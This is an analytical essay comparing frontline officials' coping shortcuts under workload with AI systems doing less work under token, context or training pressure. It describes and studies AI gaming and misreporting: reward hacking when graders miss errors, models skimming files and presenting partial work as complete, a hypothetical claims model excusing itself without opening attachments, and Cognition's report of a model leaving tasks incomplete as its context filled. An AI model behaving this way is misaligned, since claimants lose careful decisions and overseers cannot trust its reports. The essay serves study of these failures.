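Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. This number is probably too high because they base it on the larger set of estimates. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), a later study of drug patents, they again concluded that short examination times lead examiners to grant weak patents.

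Despite these reservations, this is good evidence that officials with less time do less of the most demanding work. But it tests only the effect of the hours available for each case, not the other pressures Lipsky describes, such as a crowded waiting room or clients who cannot go elsewhere. Most patent applicants have attorneys, and they can appeal or file again after a final rejection.

Patent examiners who are short of time grant more applications because a grant is the default when they find no reason to refuse, not because they are generous. In a welfare office, the applicant usually has to prove that she qualifies, so an official with too little time to chase a missing document would refuse her. If the patent result carries over to such offices, officials under time pressure will choose whichever decision takes the least work to justify, which may help or harm the client.

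### Officials who do more than they have to

Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015) looked more broadly at how frontline officials respond to stress. In *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, they reviewed studies from 1981 to 2014 and grouped the behaviour they found by whether officials move towards, away from or against their clients. Officials move towards clients when they bend a rule for someone, give a client priority or work overtime on a case. They move away from clients when they ration services, and against them when they become aggressive.

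Tummers and colleagues found that officials often moved towards clients, even under stress, which is the opposite of what Lipsky's account suggests. An official who stays late to finish a client's application saves no time by doing so, and neither does Zacka's caregiver.

*Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, by the public administration scholars Jilke and Tummers (2018), summarises research which found that counsellors who helped disabled people find work did much more for clients they considered worthy. These counsellors cut through red tape, kept cases open longer and worked overtime. One might come in at the weekend to help a client move house.

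Lipsky could answer that such help is still selective. If a counsellor takes the extra hours from her other clients, they get less help, and the office as a whole gives no more than before. If she gives up her weekend, the other clients need not lose anything. A study of only the client she helped would not show where the extra hours came from. The difference is also lost in the classification, because giving someone priority counts as a move towards clients even though others then wait longer.

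The number of studies that report helpful behaviour is also a poor guide to how common that behaviour is. Officials may be more willing to tell researchers about the rule they bent for a desperate family than about the calls they didn't return. In an earlier draft of their review, Tummers and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet defined coping precisely enough to measure how common it was.

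Even so, these findings expose a weakness in the theory. If officials under pressure may withdraw from clients, become hostile or make special efforts for them, almost any behaviour can count as coping. The claim that workload causes coping is informative only if the theory also predicts which response will follow. Frakes and Wasserman made such a prediction when they expected obviousness rejections to fall because those rejections take the most time.

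A more recent review of 165 studies, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), adds a fourth group of behaviours, "moving with clients", in which officials deliberately involve clients in the service by discussing what to do and working with them towards the policy's goals. A caseworker might draw up a plan with an unemployed client instead of handing him one. This could save effort later if the client is more likely to follow the plan, but it takes longer at the start, so it is not an obvious response to having too little time.

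The same review also supports Lipsky's consistent view that the conditions of the job explain more than the character of the people who do it. It links most coping behaviour to features of the organisation and its environment, and finds that most of it is not associated with officials' personal characteristics. Tummers and colleagues had also found that workload mattered, along with the profession and the degree of discretion.

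Mainly personal factors shape how officials think about their work and clients, Edri-Peer and Cohen (2026) conclude in *Street-level bureaucrats’ cognitive coping during public service delivery*, a review of 129 studies. Some officials respond to the demands of the job with empathy or compassion. Others become cynical or emotionally detached, sort people into categories, or see them as a different kind of person from themselves. Officials may also show moral licensing, in which having done something good makes a person feel entitled to behave less well later. Edri-Peer and Cohen connect these habits of thought to behaviour such as rationing and aggression.

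This fits poorly with Lipsky's view that overloaded officials change how they see clients to justify giving them less. If he is right, workload should strongly affect officials' beliefs as well as their behaviour. The two reviews do not refute him, because they combine studies that differ widely in method, and an association with personal factors does not show that workload has no effect. Perhaps heavy workloads push most officials towards rationing, while temperament determines whether they become cynical about it, though this is a guess. An agency that reduced its caseloads could not count on its staff thinking better of their clients.

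### Do officials prefer the easy cases?

Lipsky expected overloaded officials to cream. Researchers have tested this more directly than most of his other claims, with conflicting results.

Jilke and Tummers ran an experiment with 349 American teachers. Each teacher saw three pairs of imaginary students who wanted help with a question, and had to say which student in each pair they would help if a high workload left time for only one. The researchers varied the students' class rank, effort, race and sex independently and at random, which let them separate the effect of each trait. In a real school, weak students may also seem lazy, which makes it hard to tell which trait a teacher is reacting to.

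The teachers strongly preferred struggling students. A student in the bottom 5 percent of the class was 34 percentage points more likely to get help than one in the top 5 percent, and a student in the middle was 15 points more likely. Hard-working students had a 6-point advantage over somewhat lazy ones, but students described as neither had a 9-point advantage, so teachers were not simply rewarding effort. They also favoured black students by 12 points and Hispanic students by 9 points over white students. The student's sex made no significant difference.

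The teachers made these choices on a screen, and they may have picked the weakest student because they knew a good teacher is supposed to. The same doubt applies to their preference for minority students. Jilke and Tummers cite research in which choices between paired profiles closely matched real decisions, but they call for experiments in real settings. The participants may also have been unusually committed. The researchers emailed 7,500 members of an educators' association and received only 114 replies, so they recruited the other participants through the association's newsletter.

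A larger problem is that nobody was measuring the teachers' success. In a passage Jilke and Tummers quote, Lipsky argues that teachers want high-achieving classes because people judge them by what their students accomplish. He adds that they might not if schools judged them by how far students exceeded expectations. A teacher who wants a strong class for that reason can still give her last ten minutes to its weakest student.

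Every teacher in the experiment was also told to imagine a high workload. The results show whom teachers say they would help when they cannot help everyone, but they cannot show whether overload changes that preference, because there was no comparison group with plenty of time.

*Cream‐skimming at the frontline* (2022) reports contrary evidence from two experiments. Officials often cannot know in advance which clients will succeed, so the researchers looked at signs of what they call administrative literacy, a person's ability to obtain, understand and use information and services from public agencies. They found that public employees prioritized clients who were better prepared and communicated more effectively.

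The paper concludes that creaming owes a lot to social interaction and is more than a rational calculation of costs and benefits. But a client who arrives with the right documents and explains her problem clearly is quicker to deal with, so an official could also rationally choose her just to save time. To separate the motives, an experiment would need some clients who take little time but are unlikely to succeed, and others who take a lot of time but are likely to succeed.

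The most surprising evidence comes from the Job Training Partnership Act, which set up what Barnow and Smith describe as the primary federal training programme for disadvantaged people from 1982 to 1998. Local training centres received money according to how many trainees found work and how much they earned. This rule seemed to encourage creaming, and critics said that managers would press caseworkers to admit the most employable applicants.

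Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, tested this with records of everyone who had applied to one centre over two years. Because the records included the people the centre turned away, they could see how the caseworkers chose. They found that the caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants, and found only weak evidence that the caseworkers favoured those who stood to gain most from the training.

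Heckman, Smith and Taber suggest that the payments may have worked against the caseworkers' own wish to help the neediest, so the result does not rule out an effect of the payments on admissions. Suppose the caseworkers would have given eight places in ten to people with very poor job prospects without the payments, but gave them six in ten with the payments. The centre would still favour the least employable, even though the payments had shifted some places to people with better prospects. To measure that shift, researchers would need to see the same caseworkers choosing with and without the payments. The study also covered only one centre, which may have been unusual.

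Heckman, Heinrich and Smith's broader study of the programme, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), found that training centres did respond to the standards, but that creaming had only small effects on efficiency. Jilke and Tummers also cite a 2013 study of welfare services by Pierre Koning and Carolyn Heinrich, which they summarise as finding that providers were less likely to admit unemployed and disabled workers to performance-based programmes.

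This evidence makes it unlikely that overloaded officials generally prefer promising clients. Many seem to want to help people in greatest need, although they also respond to clients who make the work easier. Whether they cream may depend more on what the agency rewards than on how many cases they have. Lipsky already gave success measures an important part in his explanation. The evidence therefore counts more against the claim that creaming is a normal response to scarcity than against the claim that success measures encourage it.

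### Which routines have causal support?

The patent study provides the best evidence that lack of time changes how officials work. It mainly supports the claim that they skip demanding parts of an assessment and accept the decision that follows by default. It may also support part of what Lipsky calls rubber-stamping, because promoted examiners relied more on documents that applicants had supplied, which left more of the search to people with an interest in the result. But the shift was small, and an examiner can rely on an applicant's search without adopting the applicant's judgment.

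The evidence that workload causes rationing is much weaker. Lipsky's best evidence concerns what planners in New York intended, and the reviews find rationing in many kinds of frontline work. Neither shows that officials create more obstacles when their caseloads rise. A test would have to change caseloads and then record how long people waited, what officials told them and how many gave up.

The experiments on creaming show that a client's characteristics affect whom officials choose, or at least whom they say they would choose. The experiments do not show whether workload affects these choices, because they did not compare busy officials with less busy ones.

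Much the same is true of categorising. The teachers responded to a student's race even when everything else in the profile varied at random, so a category can influence a decision by itself. But they might have responded the same way with a light workload.

Lipsky's claims about what officials tell themselves rest almost entirely on description. Officials may well lower their goals or blame clients because they have too much work, but they may also bring those attitudes to the job. In their submission to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman asked for controlled experiments with examination time, because their evidence from promotions left them less certain about the cause than they wanted to be. A welfare agency could similarly choose caseworkers by lot to receive smaller caseloads, then compare their interviews with those of their colleagues.

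## Which causes of coping could an AI system share?

Patent examiners with less time drop the most demanding part of their assessment. An AI system can also do only a limited amount of work on each case, so it might do the same for much the same reason. But some of the causes in Lipsky's account are that people get tired, want promotion and need to feel that they are doing a decent job, and it is much less clear that an AI system has any counterpart to these.

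### Who has the discretion?

Lipsky's causes matter only where a person or system has a choice about how to handle a case. Older government software had almost none. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch agency for student grants changed over about thirty years. Officials once judged each student's circumstances themselves, sometimes on odd grounds. The head of the department might see a student arrive by car and conclude that he could pay for his own education. The agency began installing computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected.

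Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this change a system-level bureaucracy. The frontline officials are gone, and their discretion has passed to the people who design the system. Designers must decide what a vague legal term means before they can program it, and their decision applies to everybody. The administrative court did not accept how designers at the grants agency had translated the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

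Software like this runs the same steps on every application and so cannot take a judgment shortcut, but a language model can, because it may read more or less of a file and apply a vague term differently each time. The people who deploy the model still choose its instructions and decide how much work it may do. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution rather than simply increasing or reducing it.

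Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, compare Lipsky's officials with algorithms that make decisions about people. An official who meets an unusual case can rethink what the rule means before deciding. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that an algorithm can improve only after it has decided and someone has corrected it. When Facebook began to allow pictures of breastfeeding, its moderators had to work out whether a picture counted if the baby wasn't eating or the child was much older, and they could argue about it before ruling. YouTube's software withheld advertising income from videos with words like "transgender" in the title. When the creators removed the word and changed nothing else, the videos earned money normally.

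Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about classifiers, programs that sort each input into a category using boundaries fixed in training. A language model that does intermediate work before it answers can at least consider how a rule fits an unusual case. If it doesn't, its failure differs from the classifier's because it may have had a better procedure available, which the classifier did not.

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use the term artificial discretion for AI that supports or replaces an official's discretion. They expect it to work best on tasks that need little discretion, but are unsure at what point human judgment becomes the better choice. They also expect it to be cheap, easy to expand and more consistent than people, but worry that it could increase inequality and make agencies harder to manage.

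Their view of cost fits a program that does the same small amount of work on every case, so one more decision costs almost nothing. A language model that works through a problem before answering costs more to run the longer it works. Its operator, the organisation that deploys it, therefore has to choose between treating each case thoroughly and getting through the queue, the same conflict Lipsky found in almost every frontline job.

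### Which working conditions carry over?

The closest match to an official's limited hours is the limit an operator can set on the tokens, steps or time an AI system uses for a case. If a claimant's file is too long for the context window, the system or the software around it has to leave something out, perhaps before either has determined which pages matter. Similarly, Lipsky's officials often lacked the time to work out what they needed to know.

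An official's day can't be made much longer, but an operator can usually buy more tokens, so an AI system's scarcity often results from a spending decision. That decision may itself stem from a shortage in the office. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that American child welfare agencies with few resources, heavy workloads and high staff turnover have turned to algorithms to "do more with less". An agency that buys a system for this reason seems unlikely to spend much on tokens for each family. Lipsky's argument about demand may also apply, since an office that halves the cost of a decision may simply make twice as many. Young and colleagues warn that artificial discretion is so easy to scale that it invites overambitious projects.

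AI systems could also face vague and conflicting instructions, since a manager's request may be no clearer than the directives that officials inherit. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave folders of public service records to ten language models, most of them small or at least a year old. When the prompt left the task open, the agents nearly always read the records but produced something in only 18.7 percent of runs. This shows that vague instructions can leave work undone, but it does not show that pressure was the cause, since most of these agents kept reading until they reached the step limit.

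More computing power does not resolve a conflict between goals. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s that had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No formula could settle how much of one goal to give up for the other. An AI system faces a smaller version of the same choice when its operator tells it to be both thorough and quick.

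Scores that fail to measure quality may affect AI systems more than officials. An official can ignore the monthly figures if he doesn't care about them or expects no consequences, but training changes a model in whatever direction the score rewards. Scoring is also hardest where the work calls for judgment. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe online labour platforms where software checks a worker's answer against the most common answer or a standard one, and may refuse payment for a good answer that differs. A model trained against such a check would learn to give the expected answer even when it is wrong.

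Whether users have an alternative depends on who counts as the user. A company that pays for an AI code reviewer can change supplier, but a person whose benefit claim goes to an AI system cannot, and asking for a different caseworker won't help if every claim goes to the same model. At first, the Dutch agency that collected traffic fines left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not think the public should be able to contact it. YouTube's creators had slightly more power, and some asked their audiences to pay them through another service. As in Lipsky's account, the lack of an exit does not itself cause haste, but it removes one of the things that might correct it. The operator could change supplier, but may notice what the system costs sooner than it notices the errors.

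### What is missing or unproven?

Fatigue is the clearest difference. Young and colleagues list decision fatigue among the human weaknesses that AI could remove, and a model that starts each claim afresh should treat the five-hundredth much like the first. But if it works through many claims in one context window, the earlier claims take up room and may affect how it handles the later ones. Such an effect would resemble fatigue but have a different cause.

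An AI system has no career, so it does not benefit from good monthly results and cannot earn a transfer to a less busy post. But developers keep the versions of a model that score well, so scores can shape its behaviour even if a high score brings it nothing it wants.

Self-image is a harder cause to judge. Lipsky's officials blame their clients partly to keep feeling adequate, and Zacka (2018) asks what the job does to the official "as a moral person". An AI system can produce the same excuses. For example, it might write that a claimant supplied too little evidence when it never opened the attachment. But people have written many such excuses, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce one, so we don't need to assume that it is protecting its pride. The Knight Institute's essay calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Whether or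 not that is right, the excuse would mislead the claimant just as badly.

The last difference is that an official can see the queue in the waiting room, whereas an AI system handling one claim usually has no information about the others. The operator can run many copies at once, each handling one claim, so a longer queue need not affect any of them unless the operator responds by cutting the budget for each claim or switching to a cheaper model. In that case, the operator is doing the rationing. An agent that receives a hundred claims as one task is closer to Lipsky's official, because the more of its budget it uses on the first claim, the less it has for the others.

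### Three routes to a shortcut

The operator may impose the shortcut through settings. A benefits office might set reasoning effort to low, cap the tokens for each claim, or tell the system to read only the application form. The model could do better work without these limits. This is close to what Bovens and Zouridis describe, because one designer's choice determines what thousands of people receive. Changing the setting should be enough to remove the shortcut.

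Training may also reward the shortcut. If the developer lowers the score for every token used, the model becomes more likely to answer briefly, and it may keep doing so for a later operator who sets no limit. This can lead to hasty answers even if the developer only wanted cheaper ones. If the hasty answers still score well because the grader misses their mistakes, this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

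The situation may also prompt the shortcut during a task. An agent with a hundred claims and a fixed budget might read the first thirty files properly and skim the rest, although nobody told it to and the budget would have let it read more of them properly. This cause is the closest to coping as Lipsky describes it, but it is also the hardest to establish, because an observer has to rule out both the settings and a general habit of brevity. These causes can combine, since training may make a model skim when its budget is tight instead of asking for a larger one.

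### When does careful work pay?

An invented example shows how training could reward an unintended shortcut. Suppose an AI system decides 100 claims. Eighty are easy, and it gets 95 percent of them right whether it works quickly or carefully. The other 20 are hard, and it gets 60 percent of them right when it works quickly and 90 percent when it works carefully. Quick work takes 1 unit of effort per claim, and careful work takes 5. In training, the reward is accuracy minus a penalty, λ (lambda), for each unit of effort.

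On a hard claim, the average reward is 0.60 − λ for quick work and 0.90 − 5λ for careful work. Careful work therefore has the higher reward only if the additional 0.30 of accuracy exceeds the additional penalty of 4λ, so λ must be below 0.075. On an easy claim, careful work is no more accurate, so any penalty favours quick work, as it should.

Suppose the grader catches every error on the easy claims but only half the errors on the hard ones. Quick work is still wrong on 40 percent of hard claims, but the grader marks only 20 percent wrong, so quick work earns 0.80 − λ. Careful work earns 0.95 − 5λ. The gain from care falls to 0.15, and the limit on λ falls to 0.0375. With λ at 0.05, this grader would train the system to be hasty, whereas a perfect grader would train it to be careful.

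The table compares the two ways of handling the hard claims, assuming that the system works quickly on the easy ones.

| | Careful on hard claims | Quick on hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hard claims decided correctly | 90% | 60% |
| All claims decided correctly | 94% | 88% |
| Score from the grader | 95% | 92% |
| Units of effort | 180 | 100 |

Carelessness lowers accuracy on the hard claims by 30 points. But it lowers the measured score by only 3 points and cuts effort by 44 percent, so a developer might think it worthwhile.

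This assumes that the system can tell which claims are hard. If it can't, it has to treat all 100 the same way. Careful work then adds an average of only 6 points of accuracy for 4 more units of effort per claim, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.015. A system that is poor at recognising difficult cases could therefore learn to rush under a penalty that would not make a system better at recognising them do so.

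The example does not show what λ should be. Effort costs money, and a trivial claim does not justify a long investigation. But the operator saves the effort while the claimant bears the consequences of an error, so the λ that suits the operator may be too high for the claimant.

### Length penalties in published training

Developers train models with penalties of this kind, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) names Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) among the researchers who subtract a length penalty from a constant such as 1. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 minus a small amount for each token, so length doesn't affect the score of a wrong answer. In the claims example, exempting wrong answers from the penalty would move the limit on λ only from 0.075 to about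 0.077.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a reward with the same form as the example: 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the length of the reasoning as a share of the maximum. Under this reward, a method that raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points increases the expected reward only if the extra reasoning takes up less than 30 percent of the maximum length. The paper uses this reward to study the effect of length and does not recommend it for training.

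The same paper tested how much the length of reasoning matters, using three small models from the Qwen3 family. On questions that a model nearly always or almost never got right, length made little difference. On the questions in between, accuracy peaked near the length typical of correct answers. The hard claims in the example, at 60 percent accuracy, belong to this middle group. If the pattern holds for other kinds of work, shortcuts do the most damage on cases the system could get right with reasonable effort, and little on cases it would get wrong anyway.

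A uniform penalty is risky for this reason. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on difficult tests such as AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* suggests that the larger model it studied could lose 90 percent of its reasoning on simple problems and still answer correctly, but it also warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than a model needs.

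Treating an overlong answer as the worst outcome can have a similar effect. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a wrong answer an accuracy score of 0 and an answer that exceeds the maximum length a score of −1. With this scoring and no other penalty on effort, a quick answer to a hard claim would score higher on average than careful work if the careful work had more than about a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit, even though the quick answer is wrong two times in five.

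Many developers have since made the penalty depend on a problem's difficulty, as the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves, so that it can reason longer on them. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) reports that a model trained with a penalty tied to its success rate became brief on familiar problems and stayed thorough on hard ones.

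These results show that a length penalty need not produce careless work. But the adjustment depends on measuring difficulty correctly, and a weak grader distorts that measurement too. Suppose the developer scales the penalty by the share of claims that the system gets right. For quick work on hard claims, a perfect grader would record 60 percent and reduce the penalty to 60 percent of its usual size. The grader that misses half the errors would record 80 percent and reduce the penalty only to 80 percent. Mathematics problems with answer keys largely avoid this difficulty, but benefit claims and harassment complaints often don't, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that the method would work for them.

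### Four tests of coping

An AI system can fall short for reasons unrelated to coping, such as being unable to do better. If it gets a claim wrong no matter how long it works, it has not taken a shortcut, because it had no better procedure to use.

An AI system that leaves work out may be doing what it was told. An operator who asks for a one-paragraph summary should expect it to omit things. The system may also be waiting for instructions. Kozachek and Srivastava found that the agent said it needed an instruction in 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, and their software gave it no way to ask a user for one. A supervisor who saw only the empty output might mistake this for neglect.

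An AI system may instead have learned a misleading statistical cue, as YouTube's software apparently did with the word "transgender". The Knight Institute's essay explains that training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations. Errors like these can occur even with an unlimited budget.

Four tests help to separate coping from these explanations, and none of them requires a view on what goes on inside the system:

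1. The shortfall grows with pressure. Researchers can give the system the same claims with several different budgets.
2. It falls mainly on costly cases. The set should include unusual claims that are quick to check and ordinary ones that are laborious, because otherwise a problem with rare cases could pass for a problem with costly ones.
3. The system presents its work as full service. Researchers can compare what the answer claims with the record of which files the system opened.
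4. The shortfall shrinks when the pressure is lifted. Researchers can restore the budget and run the same claims again.

| Explanation | Grows with pressure | Falls on costly cases | Presented as full service | Shrinks when pressure is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inability | No | Often | Possibly | No |
| Obedience | Only if the instructions change | Depends on the instructions | Not usually | Only if the instructions change |
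| Misleading cue | No | No, on unusual cases | Often | No |

Real cases will be harder to classify. When a file is too long for the context window, the amount left unread depends on the space available, but the system could not have read the part that didn't fit. It helps to check whether the system had budget left when it stopped and whether it disclosed that part of the file was missing. If the operator imposed the limit, the third test should cover the whole service, because a model may accurately report that it read only the application form while the office tells the claimant that it reviewed all the evidence.

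Shortcuts learned in training need a different version of the tests, because the pressure came from the reward and a larger budget may not undo the habit. Researchers would have to compare models that differ only in the penalty that encouraged haste, or retrain the affected model without it. Officials may have the same problem, since someone who learned to interview under a heavy caseload might keep interrupting people after the caseload falls.

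The patent evidence meets the first two tests. It arguably meets the third, because the public cannot tell from a hastily granted patent that the examiner was short of time. It cannot meet the last, because the study did not follow any examiners whose hours went back up.

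## Do AI systems do less work when cost, context or time is short?

AI developers sell control over how much work a model does on each request, so models do less by design when an operator pays for less reasoning. Similarly, the patent office gets less searching from an examiner with fewer hours. It is harder to find out whether these reductions cut work that a case needed, and whether models also do less when nobody has told them to.

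### Effort settings

Anthropic's Claude models offer up to five levels of effort, from low to max. The level affects every token the model produces, so a lower level means less reasoning and fewer searches and other tool calls, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* (as of November 2026). In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user, as Anthropic explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

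Other developers have similar settings. FutureSearch, an AI company, distinguishes these effort settings from caps on the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. An effort setting is more like a manager asking staff to be quick than like closing the office at five o'clock, because the model still has to determine what to leave out.

Doing less work on some requests can work well. At low effort, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, though less than at higher effort. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that the model may reason before one answer and skip it before the next in the same conversation. Most of the savings should therefore come from easy requests, provided the model can tell which ones are easy. Officials face the same difficulty, since a claim that looks routine on the application form may not be.

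Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model for high-volume work such as classifying documents. Anthropic says the model is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it runs at low effort as an agent with long instructions. Anthropic recommends low effort for short, simple tasks and high effort for longer ones, but an agency with a large backlog of complicated claims may choose low effort anyway because it is cheapest. Anthropic doesn't say how often the model skips something, or whether the skipped checks would have changed the result.

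A model can do less work without hiding it. In Claude Code, a model at low effort tends to ask the user for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. This shows the user what is missing, but it also shifts the work to them. If a benefits agent did the same, a claimant might have to track down a date that was already in the file. Lipsky's officials rationed their services in a similar way, by making people fetch documents.

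Many operators never choose a level, which leaves Anthropic to judge how much work their cases need. Most Claude models default to high, but Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 default to medium. An operator who replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else therefore gets a lower setting. The new model may still do better work, and Anthropic advises testing each model afresh because the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models.

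### Cheaper models and usage limits

A developer can send some requests to a cheaper model instead of asking one model to do less. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT answered most questions with a fast model and sent harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. This is a form of screening, because the router has to estimate how difficult a question is before either model has worked on it.

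OpenAI trained the router partly on which answers users preferred and when they switched models. These signals are useful if people notice bad answers, but a user who asks about an unfamiliar legal problem may be happy with a wrong answer that sounds confident. OpenAI also used measured correctness, which helps only with questions whose answers it can check.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped this automatic switching for users on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder says the likely reason is that most users don't want to wait several minutes for an answer, and notes that OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. Both explanations may be right, since quicker answers save the company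 money and shorten the wait for users.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, by the end of October 2026 the company was moving free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. These users could select "Think" for harder questions, but this also used Luna. Plus subscribers could choose medium or high reasoning with a stronger model, and the next level up required a more expensive plan. The amount of work ChatGPT does on a hard question therefore depends heavily on the user's plan.

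How much work an AI system does can also depend on how many questions the person has already asked. In June 2026, OpenAI allowed Plus and Go subscribers 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, then switched them to a mini version no matter how difficult the next question was. Someone with a complicated problem probably sends more messages, so the switch may well come in the middle of the cases that need the better model. Limits on the free plan could also vary with system conditions.

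Organisations can ration their own staff's access to stronger models in the same way. OpenAI let administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise send automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model that used no credits. Employees could still select the stronger model manually if it was enabled, but they had to know it was worth doing.

The developer or operator rations the service through these limits, and the model itself has not taken shortcuts. The restriction starts when usage is high and ends when the allowance resets, so it meets the first and last tests of coping. OpenAI is fairly open about it. It publishes the rules and tells users when an allowance resets, if it has that information. But a tenant who receives a letter that a housing officer drafted with ChatGPT can't tell which model wrote it. The rules also don't show how much worse the cheaper model's answers are, though there may be little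 difference for simple questions.

### What happened when Anthropic lowered the default

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level for Claude Opus 4.6 from high to medium. Users had complained that the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable.

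Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change within the program and now made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April. Later that month, it conceded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

Two other changes make the effect of the lower default hard to measure. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. From 16 to 20 April, Claude Code instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. The first complaints came in early March, before either change, so the lower default probably explains some of them, but it may explain little of what users experienced in April.

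Anthropic measured the effect of the word limits more carefully. Its engineers had tested the limits for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though the instruction only asked the model to write less. This is a small effect on a single evaluation, but it is better evidence of a cause than the complaints are, because the comparison isolated the instruction.

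Worryingly, Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems customers were reporting. A developer who averages results over many ordinary tasks may see little change even if results on the difficult tasks have become much worse, as in the invented example of the 100 claims.

Many customers suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, when it had also tightened usage limits. But it attributed the decline in quality to the three changes and said that it never degrades its models on purpose. It said it lowered the effort level because of waiting times and users' token allowances. These are real pressures, but they don't show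 that Anthropic was unable to supply the higher level.

The outside figures Nolan cites are inconclusive. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality, but one can't tell from a single figure which of the three changes caused it. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1, which is hardly evidence of a decline.

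A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". If other users had the same experience, performance fell mainly on demanding work, as the second test of coping requires. To check this, Anthropic would have to publish separate results for easy and hard tasks, each at medium and high effort.

### When the context window seems to be filling up

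The cases so far began with a person's decision. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed something closer to coping when it rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that this was the first model its engineers had seen that kept track of its own context window. As the window filled, the model began to summarise its progress and hurried to finish. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left.

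Cognition calls this "context anxiety", though the behaviour doesn't require the model to feel anything. The model's estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low, so it was reacting to a shortage that did not yet exist. Lipsky's officials also held back time for emergencies that might never come, but they usually knew how much time they had left.

Telling the model at the start of a conversation not to hurry wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. It worked better to use a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then stopped taking these shortcuts. With the larger window, a model that has used 180,000 tokens has filled only 18 percent of its context, compared with 90 percent of a 200,000-token window.

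This remedy helps to separate two explanations. A model may do worse on a long task because it can't use so much text well, or because it reduces its effort. If the length of the text were the whole problem, enlarging the window without filling it should not have helped. It did help, so the apparent shortage of space was probably responsible.

Of the evidence here, Cognition's account comes closest to meeting the four tests. The model took shortcuts as the apparent pressure grew and stopped when the pressure was lifted. But Cognition does not report how often the model took shortcuts, whether it did so mainly on laborious tasks, or whether it presented unfinished work as finished. The account describes one company's experience with one model from September 2025, and Cognition published no experiment that others could repeat.

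Cognition suspects that training contributed to this behavior. The model ran many tool calls in parallel when its context window was nearly empty and became more cautious as the window filled, which suggested to the engineers that it had learned how many tokens its tools would use. If so, the behavior is a trained habit triggered by the situation, and Cognition's remedy would hide the trigger without removing the habit.

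The model also wrote more notes for itself when its context window was short. Sometimes it used more tokens on summaries than on the task, and the summaries could leave out important details. An official who spends the afternoon documenting a case instead of investigating it makes a similar mistake. Total work doesn't fall in either case, so an operator who looked only at token use would miss the shift away from the task.

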